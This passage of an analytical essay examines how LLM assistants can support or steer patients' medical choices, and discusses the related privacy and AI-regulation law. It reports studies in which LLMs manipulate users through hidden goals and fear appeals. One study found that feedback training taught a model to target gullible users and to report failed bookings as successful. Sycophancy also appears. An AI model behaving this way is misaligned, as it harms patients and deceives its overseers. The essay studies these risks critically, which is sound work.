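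The diaries can't show which happened more often. All 25 patients used LLMs, so there was no comparison group, and patients may feel more capable without understanding more. The researchers had also told them at the start that an LLM does not replace medical care, a warning that other users may never get. Although four weeks is long for a study of this kind, it is a short time in the course of a chronic disease.

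### Satisfaction, knowledge, values and health

In these studies, "better" refers to quite different results. Ruth and Nora, the two invented patients with throat cancer, show how the measures can conflict. Both chose radiation, Ruth because she had the wrong survival figure for surgery and Nora because she would rather risk death than lose her voice.

| Measure | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the consultation | Probably | Probably |
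| Knows the survival figures | No | Yes |
| Gets the treatment she asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Gets the treatment that fits her values | No | Yes |
| Chance of survival | 40% | 40% |

Only the measures of knowledge and fit with values show that something went wrong for Ruth. The knee trial measured whether patients got the treatment they asked for, so Ruth would count as a success. Jayakumar and colleagues left out the 19 knowledge questions in their questionnaire, partly because most were about surgery and partly to spare patients the effort. Their 91% figure is therefore not comparable with Cochrane's measure, which also requires the patient to be informed.

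Satisfaction is easy to measure, but it often changes independently of other outcomes, such as understanding. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial in which some patients could ask an early GPT model about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They understood the risks much better than patients who had only a doctor's explanation, but were no more satisfied. In the Chinese trial of lessons, understanding rose by 0.61 points and satisfaction by 0.08. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed most of the benefit in both trials.

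Satisfaction can also rise without any sign of a better decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. For two-thirds of them, the chatbot took a history in about three and a half minutes and sent the specialist a summary. When patients used it without help from staff, consultations fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1, yet these patients found it easier to communicate and felt the doctor paid more attention. Specialists' notes were much the same with or without the chatbot, and the trial did not report whether treatments fitted patients' values.

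Doctors in the trial may not have spent the time they saved on discussion, since they saw 15% more patients per shift than comparable colleagues. Seeing more patients helps where hospitals are overcrowded, but three minutes is little time to compare options, and even a good summary of symptoms doesn't include preferences that nobody asked about. Di Palma and colleagues found that only a minority of their 21 sources directly measured the quality of the shared decision. Many measured accuracy, ease of use or workload instead.

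Health outcomes can be the most misleading measure of an aid for a preference-sensitive decision, even though they seem the most objective. Suppose an aid helped patients like Nora recognise how much they value their voices and choose radiation. More of them would die, so the aid would appear harmful in a trial that measured only survival.

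## How AI assistance can shift a patient's choice

If more patients choose radiation after using an AI aid, the aid may have helped them recognise what they value, or it may have pushed them towards radiation. Counting their choices can't show which happened, because the difference depends on how the aid changed their minds and whether they could have noticed and resisted its influence.

### One conversation, several kinds of influence

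Suppose Nora knows the survival figures and prefers radiation because of how much she values her voice. She then talks the decision over with an AI assistant. Each item in this table could move her towards surgery.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant does | How it affects her |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows that 60 in 100 patients survive with surgery and 40 with radiation | Gives her facts she can check |
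| Rational persuasion | Argues, citing studies, that people often adapt to a disability better than they expected | Gives her a reason she can examine and reject |
| Nudging | Lists surgery first and fills in the surgeon's appointment form | Makes one option easier and leaves the other open |
| Manipulation | Mentions her daughter whenever she hesitates, having learned that she dreads leaving her | Uses a fear to cut her thinking short |
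| Deception | Claims that radiation usually destroys the voice too | Gives her a false belief |

These distinctions follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Both papers use "persuasion" broadly, to include rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat deception as a type of manipulation. According to Jones and Bergen, someone who has changed her mind for good reasons understands why and can stand by her new belief, whereas someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played".

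The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. A good counsellor might also mention Nora's daughter, because Nora may want to weigh leaving her, but bringing up the daughter every time Nora hesitates is different. The claim about adapting to disability is true on average, but an assistant that makes it only to patients who refuse surgery is selecting facts to get a result. Jones and Bergen describe the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

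Many definitions of manipulation also require an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether an LLM can have one. Other definitions include careless influence. Nora has less reason to care about this dispute than a court might, since the pressure on her is the same either way.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Suppose an assistant frightened Ruth, who has the wrong survival figure, into choosing surgery. She would get the treatment that fits her values but still not know why it fits them, and the assistant would have bypassed her judgement. This would count as a success on a measure of whether treatments match patients' values.

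### Values built into the model

An assistant can push a patient without anyone planning it, because LLMs lean towards some treatments before they have any information about her. This is called the model's default value orientation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured it in four LLMs using two short cases drawn from the care notes of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

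Each LLM received each case under 13 conditions, for a total of 104 trials. The patient expressed no preference in one condition and made a statement in each of the other 12, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life, or that she would take higher risks for a better outcome. The LLM made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the rating should move.

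| LLM | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the largest possible | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

The models' default ratings differed most for the patient with chest discomfort, whose treatment GPT-5.2 rated 4 and Claude and Gemini both rated 2. A patient who expressed no preference would therefore get different advice depending on which model her clinic had bought.

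All four LLMs marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every trial. This is weak evidence that the values affected the recommendations, because the instructions told the LLMs to take preferences into account and gave them a true-or-false field to fill in. The recommendations shifted by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, which conflicts with the study's index of 0.13 to 0.27, or 13% to 27%. Dividing the average shift by four twice gives the lower figures.

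It is hard to tell whether even 13% is too little, because nobody has established how far a recommendation should move. A patient with chest discomfort, for example, may need urgent tests regardless of how she feels about cost. The index also understates some shifts, because an LLM that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction and so can never score above 0.5. The experiment can't rank the four models, since it used only two cases, ran each once and had no clinician check the ratings. It does show that an LLM can report having considered a patient's values when its recommendation has hardly changed.

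Basu also tried six ways to make GPT-5.2 more responsive, but only on the chest case. Telling it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Two other instructions, to score each option against her values and to state its own leaning first, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied the choices LLMs make instead of using self-ratings. They prepared 50 cases, each with two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging him. Twelve LLMs answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

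In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical LLM gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent when the physicians were split. A single physician asked ten times might also repeat the same answer, so consistency alone isn't a fault. But the LLMs usually discussed the values on both sides before choosing, so a patient could read what looked like a balanced answer without knowing that another model, or half the physicians, would have chosen the other option.

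To find what each LLM prioritised, Chandak and colleagues labelled every option by whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. They then calculated the weights that best explained the choices. Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the LLMs, including GPT-5.2. The weights for the other eight fell within the range of individual physicians. Every case stated what the patient or surrogate wanted, so a low weight on autonomy suggests that an LLM often recommended something else. The exact weights depend on the labels, though. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 LLMs kept the same top priority.

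### Tailoring help and tailoring pressure

A user model lets an assistant use information about a particular patient as well as its defaults. If the model records that a patient dreads hospital visits, the assistant can tell her how many each treatment needs and help her plan the journeys. It could also steer her towards surgery by mentioning the weeks of radiation visits each time she leans towards radiation and leaving out the visits that follow surgery. In both cases, its statements would be true and would draw on the same entry in the model. Jones and Bergen point out that an LLM can also ask questions to learn more about someone, remember the answers, and hold back an argument until it has enough information to present it effectively.

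Studies disagree about how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. The second result is only partly reassuring, because an assistant can choose which facts to supply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people, but an LLM that is only as persuasive as a person can still talk to far more patients.

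Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health part, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with a lower risk of side effects. Some participants read cards that favoured one supplement. Others talked to the LLM, which had hidden instructions to promote one. In one version, it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

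The LLM had less influence on health choices than on financial or political ones. With the manipulative instructions, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version significantly affected whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants found the LLM repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training. The cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews by other users. The experiment didn't give the LLM a profile of each participant, and choosing a sleep supplement is very different from choosing a cancer treatment.

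The political conversations also suggest that testing such systems by counting manipulative phrases would reveal little about how much they change people's minds, although it would reveal something about how they treat people. The LLM used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions were about equally effective, and conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds.

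### A trial that counted influence as success

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, ran a randomised trial with 189 patients with advanced cancer in an emergency department. Each patient read structured advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The main outcome was how much the advice changed patients' scores on a scale of care preferences. The researchers aimed to show that the LLMs were no worse than the clinician at changing these scores.

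They succeeded. The average change differed from the clinician group's by 0.1 points with DeepSeek and 0.3 with ChatGPT, and the confidence intervals ruled out a difference of 1.7 points or more, the researchers' chosen limit, in either direction. Yu and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' advice was easier to read and led to higher satisfaction, but they found no significant difference in satisfaction (p = 0.58).

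Many people overestimate how often resuscitation works, so accurate advice should change some patients' preferences. But a changed preference doesn't show whether the patient learned the odds or was frightened or worn down by the advice. By this measure, a misleading leaflet that changed preferences as much as the clinician did would also count as a success. Because every patient received advice, the trial also can't show how much their answers would have changed without it. It would have been more informative to check, after the advice, whether patients knew their chance of survival and whether their preference fitted the goals they had described beforehand.

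### Agreeing with the patient

An assistant can also fail a patient by simply agreeing with her, which researchers call sycophancy. This looks like respect for her views, but it leaves her mistakes uncorrected. If Ruth mistakenly believes that fewer than half of patients survive surgery and tells an assistant she has ruled it out for that reason, an agreeable assistant would praise her for knowing what she wants. She would leave more confident in a choice based on a wrong number.

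*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes how a patient's account of her symptoms can influence an LLM's answer. If she already favours a diagnosis and emphasises the symptoms that fit it, the LLM has less information to work with and may favour the same diagnosis. ChatGPT Health showed a similar weakness when a message played down the symptoms.

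Telling developers to make assistants more responsive to patients could make this worse unless they distinguish patients' values from their factual beliefs. For example, an assistant should accept what Nora says about her voice but correct Ruth's survival figure.

### When approval is the reward

Developers can train an LLM on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Honest, useful answers earn approval, but flattery can too, and the training rewards any answer that earns it. A system rewarded for getting its proposals accepted has the same problem. In the acceptance formula, acceptance could rise because the explanation is clearer or because what the patient wants has changed.

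Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM that already had safety training, talk to simulated users. They then trained it towards replies the simulated users liked and away from replies the simulated users disliked, and repeated the process with the new version.

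In therapy-like conversations, the simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the LLM learned to provide it within a few rounds. In a booking task, users reacted badly when told of an error, so the LLM learned to report failed bookings as successful.

The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic by having only 2% of them reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The LLM learned to use these hints to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A medical assistant with a user model might already have the same information organised. A record that a patient defers to experts and finds figures difficult is useful both for explaining things to her and for exploiting her.

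The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the LLM's scores on published safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using a second LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the first LLM learned to talk users out of travelling instead. When Williams and colleagues had the LLM write out its reasoning, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

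These results come from small models from 2024 and simulated users whose reactions the researchers designed. They show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when a few users reward it, but not how often real patients would reward it. But the incentive doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. If some patients reward bad advice and the system can identify them, giving them bad advice raises its score.

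### Which version of the patient counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual alignment methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. If a system designed to satisfy people's preferences can also influence them, changing those preferences may be easier than satisfying the ones people already have.

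Suppose a patient with diabetes asks an assistant to help her keep to a strict diet and rates the assistant out of 10 every week. Her ratings depend on whether she still cares about the diet.

| | Assistant encourages the diet | Assistant tells her the diet hardly matters | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| After she has stopped caring | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If the assistant keeps encouraging her, it earns 6 points a week. If it tells her that the diet hardly matters, it earns 2 points in the first week, because she still cares, and 9 a week once she has stopped caring. Encouragement earns more over two weeks (12 points against 11) but less over three (18 against 20). A system that maximises her ratings over three weeks or more will therefore talk her out of her own goal, and she will end up more satisfied than before.

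Judging the assistant over a shorter period would remove the incentive in this example. But Carroll and colleagues show that it can't remove every such incentive, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately and cause harm later. A soothing answer to a worrying symptom could work the same way.

Another approach is to judge the assistant by the patient's preferences at a single point in time. Using only her original preferences would protect her diet. But if she had arrived believing that the diet hardly mattered, the assistant would keep telling her so, even after she began to have doubts. Using her final preferences is worse, because it rewards the assistant for changing her preferences until she approves of what it did.

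Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the patient would prefer it to having no assistant. In the diabetes example, this rules out both the bad advice, which the present patient rates below 5, and the encouragement, which the changed patient would rate below 5. The assistant could do nothing, because the rule lets the changed patient block the encouragement, even though she would exist only if the assistant had given the bad advice.

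The numbers also can't show whether a change is good. Suppose the assistant were instead helping her get over a fear of injections. She might rate it 2 in the first week, when she hates the exercises, and 9 once the fear has gone. The ratings would be the same as for the bad advice, but most people would call this treatment. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples seem welcome too. To tell the cases apart, we have to know what changed her mind and whether she would accept that as a good reason.

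### Values that change unnoticed

In a philosophical paper, Buijsman and colleagues argue that a choice can fit the values a person holds when she makes it and still not be authentic, because those values may have come from a process she had no part in. They propose that for a change of values to be authentic, the person must at least be able to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits the commitments that matter most to her.

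A patient with kidney disease might talk every week for a year to an assistant that leans towards prolonging life. Its answers tend to mention survival first and travel or tiredness later. By the time she has to decide about dialysis, she thinks of survival as the main question. Nobody has lied to her, and dialysis now fits her values. But if she used to care most about her independence and can't tell that this has changed, or why, her choice fails the test that Buijsman and colleagues propose.

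Two experiments suggest that a biased AI can shift people's judgements. In one, people who had classified medical images with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In the other, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their own opinions afterwards tended to match the side it favoured. Only 10% noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it didn't.

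This evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. One experiment measured errors in sorting images, which aren't values, and the other measured opinions about social media, which are hardly among a person's deepest commitments. Neither followed people for long. In the study of 200 adults mentioned earlier, talking to an LLM did shift people's priorities, but only temporarily. Nobody has tested in patients the prediction that small shifts add up over a year of conversations.

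The awareness condition of Buijsman and colleagues requires only that a person could become aware that her values have changed, which most people can do when somebody points it out. This is more plausible than requiring actual awareness, since people absorb values from parents, friends and doctors without noticing. To help a patient notice such changes, a system could keep a dated record of what she said mattered to her and show it to her before a major decision. If she read that she had put independence first in January, she could decide whether her priorities had changed because she had learned something or had drifted without her noticing.

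Buijsman and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses of this kind, which they call positive friction, and systems that adapt to each user's values. Adaptation needs care because an assistant that adapts too readily becomes sycophantic. An assistant that adapts to the values a patient expressed at the start may also hold her to them after she has begun to change her mind.

### No presentation is neutral

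Defenders of AI assistance can reply that all of this applies to doctors as well. A doctor also has to list one option first and choose how to word a survival rate, and McNeil's experiment showed that the wording can change the choice. Doctors also have their own leanings. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. In Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative model, a good doctor is even supposed to argue for some values over others.

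The reply is right that no adviser could avoid influencing a patient. Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing. For a patient, that baseline is a hurried appointment with a doctor who also has leanings.

Some kinds of influence are more acceptable than others. A designer who has to put one treatment first can randomise the order or choose the order that patients understand best without steering them, but choosing the order that leads most of them to choose surgery is steering.

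The leanings of different doctors partly cancel out, but a hospital's patients may all be influenced by the leanings of a single LLM. Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 LLMs varied less in their values than the physicians did, so a patient might get a real second opinion by asking a second model, though she would have to know that the first one had leanings.

### Testing for support and steering

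After talking with a supportive assistant, Ruth should know the correct survival figure and switch to surgery, while Nora should usually still prefer radiation. If both switch, the assistant is probably pushing surgery, and if neither does, it has failed to inform Ruth. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a trial by measuring patients' knowledge and values before the conversation and seeing whose choices change. Someone other than the assistant should take those measurements. Even then, the questions may partly shape the preferences they are meant to record.

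Researchers can run a first version of this test without patients, by changing the patient's values in a case and keeping the medical facts the same. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences about values in their cases, three LLMs changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the original wording again. When the sentences expressed the opposite values, the LLMs changed 23% of their recommendations. Recommendations should change more often when the values are reversed than when they are only reworded, but nobody knows how often, because in some cases the medical facts ought to outweigh the patient's preference.

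Advice that responds to values can still push patients toward one option, so a trial also has to vary the assistant. Patients could be randomly assigned to one of two assistants with different defaults, both acceptable to their doctors. Patients with similar values should then choose similarly whichever assistant they use. If 55% chose surgery with one assistant and 40% with the other, the 15-percentage-point difference would be due to the software. Unlike the supplement experiment, this trial would not require giving an assistant a hidden goal. Comparing only the two assistants would miss a leaning they shared, so a third group should have an ordinary consultation.

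Some patients will change their values for good reasons, and the trial shouldn't count that as steering. Before treatment begins, a researcher could ask each patient who changed her mind why she did, show her what the assistant had emphasised or left out, and ask for her choice again a few days later. A patient who learned something from the conversation should be able to explain what she learned and will probably keep her choice. If a patient reverses her choice after learning how the assistant presented the options, she didn't have a fair chance to resist its influence.

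Average results could still hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose an assistant steers 2% of patients to surgery every time and advises everyone else properly. If half of that 2% would have chosen surgery anyway, the overall share rises only from 50% to 51%, and a trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would be far easier to give the assistant pairs of conversations that are identical except that one patient sounds sure of herself and the other sounds dependent on its approval. The explanations may reasonably differ, but if the recommended treatment also differs, the assistant is responding to how easily the patient can be led.

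## Consent, control and legal duties

Researchers can test an assistant on pairs of invented patients, but a real patient sees only her own conversation. If a hospital's system estimates that Nora values life without a voice at 0.8, she can't object unless she knows the estimate exists. She needs some control over the system's model of her, and European privacy law already gives her part of that control.

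### Control over a model of oneself

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. Its examples include predicting someone's health, preferences or behaviour, so a user model of a patient counts as profiling.

| What the patient needs | What could go wrong without it | What the GDPR gives her |
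|---|---|---|
| To know that the model exists | An assistant adapts to her fears without her noticing | The hospital must tell her what data it uses and why |
| To see and correct it | The system treats a wrong estimate as her opinion | Access to her data and correction of inaccurate data |
| To limit its uses | The hospital uses a note about her fears to promote a treatment | New uses must be compatible with the original purpose or have their own legal basis |
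| To refuse it without losing care | She agrees only because she needs treatment | Strong protection if the hospital relies on her consent, weaker if it relies on another legal ground |
| To keep it from insurers and relatives | Her honest answers raise her premiums or start a family quarrel | Extra restrictions on health data, but no complete ban on insurers using them |

If the system has recorded 0.8 and Nora says 0.6, Article 16 of the GDPR lets her have the figure changed. A prediction is harder to correct because it may be accurate even when it doesn't fit her. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities give the example of a medical practice whose computer places someone in a group likely to get heart disease. The profile can be statistically correct even if that person never becomes ill, though the person may add a statement to it. Similarly, a hospital could correctly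 record that 80% of patients like Nora choose surgery. She could add that she is one of the other 20%, but Article 16 doesn't require the system to give her statement more weight than the prediction. The rule that Di Palma and colleagues propose, under which her own words take precedence, would protect her better.

An LLM fine-tuned on a patient's letters has no single entry for her values, so there may be nothing to edit. Its developers would have to retrain it or add her correction as an instruction that overrides its predictions. People seem willing to use such controls, since most of those who trained the advance care planning agent revised their preferences. No trial has tested whether correcting a user model leads to treatment that fits patients better.

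Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If a hospital almost always followed a model's predictions of patients' preferences, those predictions might also count as automated decisions, although it is unsettled whether the ruling applies to medical treatment.

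The right to refuse is the weakest of the five. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, but hospitals can usually process health data for care without asking for consent. A patient can therefore have a right to refuse an operation but no right to a consultation in which nobody has modelled her, though hospitals could still offer one.

*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients in the United States have a legal right to free electronic access to their health information. They can also ask a hospital to amend its records. However, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals share relevant information with insurers for payment without patients' permission, and it generally doesn't cover chatbots that patients choose themselves.

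### Changes to the European rules

The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. The governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition could leave some patient data unprotected once a hospital had replaced the names with codes. The European Commission's original proposal would have let organisations refuse excessive requests for access or charge for them, though Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* notes that it kept the duty to tell people about profiling. The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' first draft appeared to drop that change.

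The most disputed part is a proposed Article 88bis on using personal data for AI. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb argues that the article would make such use lawful almost automatically, without consent, even for chats and social media posts from decades ago. A personalised patient preference predictor would learn from these kinds of material. The text refers to people's existing right to object, but noyb does not consider this a real safeguard. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules remain in force.

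### How much AI patients want

Patients may want more help from AI with some decisions than with others, but a right to refuse AI treats the choice as all or nothing. Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, studied this with 27 women who were pregnant or had recently been. Twelve gave interviews and 15 answered an online survey. All of them went through a story about a pregnancy with a risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, and decided how much calcium to take and when to deliver the baby early if the condition developed.

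For each decision, they could do without AI or choose one of three invented tools. A calculator showed the risks of any plan the woman entered, an adviser recommended plans, and a "virtual doctor" made the decision itself.

| Choice | Calcium dose | Date of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 5 |
| Calculator | 11 | 4 |
| Adviser | 9 | 16 |
| Virtual doctor | 4 | 2 |

The totals suggest that women wanted more guidance when the stakes were higher. Ten gave the AI a larger role in the delivery decision than in the calcium decision, but eight gave it a smaller one. One woman who switched from the calculator to the adviser was afraid of overlooking the best option. Another switched from the virtual doctor to the adviser because she wanted more room for discussion.

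Having had complications also seemed to make women more willing to use AI. All 11 women who had had them used AI for both decisions, while six of the other 16 refused it at least once. One woman who had had gestational diabetes wanted the virtual doctor to control her calcium because "the less you can do, the better". Nobody wanted AI to help set the delivery date without a clinician involved.

During the study, two women who had rejected AI became interested once they saw what the tools did, and another said that a single piece of bad advice would end her trust. Kim and colleagues had the story end well whatever the women chose, to keep trust high, so the proportions might be different in a real pregnancy. The variety of preferences is still a good reason not to rely on a form that patients sign once at registration. A clinic could ask again before each major decision and after any serious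 mistake by the AI.

### What patients must hear before they agree

Agreeing to be modelled is separate from agreeing to treatment. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators almost everywhere require informed consent to treatment, but that countries differ on what doctors must disclose.

In the UK, the leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which gave her baby a 9% to 10% risk of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor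 knows or should know that this particular patient would. Some US states also judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others judge it by what doctors normally disclose.

A user model could help a doctor meet the second half of the British test. If it records that Nora sings in a choir, the doctor has a reason to discuss even a small risk to her voice from radiation. The model could also increase the doctor's liability. A court might decide that the doctor should have known about the choir because it was recorded in the hospital's system, even if nobody had opened that part of the record.

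The duty to disclose is meant to prevent patients from choosing without knowing the odds, as Ruth did. A signed consent form is poor evidence that a patient knew them. Better evidence supports using decision aids and teach-back to inform patients and check what they understood.

### Telling patients about the AI

Campos and colleagues describe a patient who exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic about prescriptions and an appointment. When she arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

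Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. Messages about administrative matters, such as appointments, are also exempt. Some of Jennifer's messages might therefore need no notice. Texas has had a broader rule since January 2026, requiring healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

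These rules prevent one kind of deception, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. Hanna's *The Third Thing(?) in the Ring* summarises a study in which 1,454 people rated answers to medical questions from doctors and ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic whether or not they knew who had written them, although they rated any answer higher if they believed a doctor had written it. In the experiment described earlier, believing that wrong advice came from an AI did not protect doctors from it. The patient could know that Jennifer is a chatbot without knowing whether its answers are correct, or that it has a model of her.

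### The clinician as a check, or the AI as an adviser

Much of the law relies on a clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) shows why this is difficult. In its example, a doctor judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI marks it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's assessment, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra paperwork and, if the AI was right, a delayed diagnosis for which the doctor may be liable.

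Hanna describes an analysis in *The BMJ* that compares two arrangements. In the "industrial loop", the AI produces a recommendation, and the clinician approves or overrides it before passing it on to the patient. The clinician becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that may have begun with the developer or the hospital. In the other arrangement, the clinician and patient reason together and the AI advises them both, while regulators and institutions take over much of the work of ensuring the system is safe.

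The second arrangement suits shared decisions better. Nora could see that the system had put her value at 0.8 and object before it affected the recommendation. Patients can also catch some factual mistakes. When the arthritis tool recommended methotrexate to people who had already taken it, many of them could have pointed this out, whereas a regulator checking average performance could not. But the patient would be directly exposed to the AI's leanings, and may be less able than her doctor to recognise bad medical advice.

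No trial has compared the two arrangements. In a white paper, Shared CAIRE reports a project that tried several arrangements with clinicians and actors playing patients. In one, the AI spoke to the patient first and the clinician later approved or vetoed the result. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when the AI and the clinician disagreed. One study reviewed by Giorgetti and colleagues found that people who had had bowel surgery saw AI as an adviser and wanted surgeons to be free to depart from its recommendations. This suggests that patients would accept the second arrangement, but it is not evidence that the arrangement is safer.

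Clinicians will still have to check some advice. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Time is probably the hardest of these to provide, and a clinician who has all four can still trust the system too much because of automation bias. In a Viewpoint that appears in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call clinician oversight more symbolic than protective. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) discusses Price's proposal to give clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties for now and eventually require some systems to be safe without constant supervision. That would be more honest than relying on checks that hurried doctors can't perform, but developers would have to provide much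 stronger evidence.

### Oversight in American and European law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information to support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

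In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA adds that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In a preference-sensitive decision, more than one option is appropriate, so software that simply told Nora's surgeon to operate should fall outside this concession. The exemption addresses blind reliance on a machine, but it depends on whether clinicians could check the advice, not whether they do, and it doesn't require the advice to reflect what the patient wants.

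Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must design them so that people can supervise them, and hospitals must assign competent staff to do it. A compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, adds that these staff need the authority and the technical means to switch a system off. But *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that supervising clinicians depend on instructions that they, and often their hospitals, cannot verify.

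These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved measures to simplify the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, European hospitals have to rely mainly on device regulation, privacy law and their own rules.

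### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

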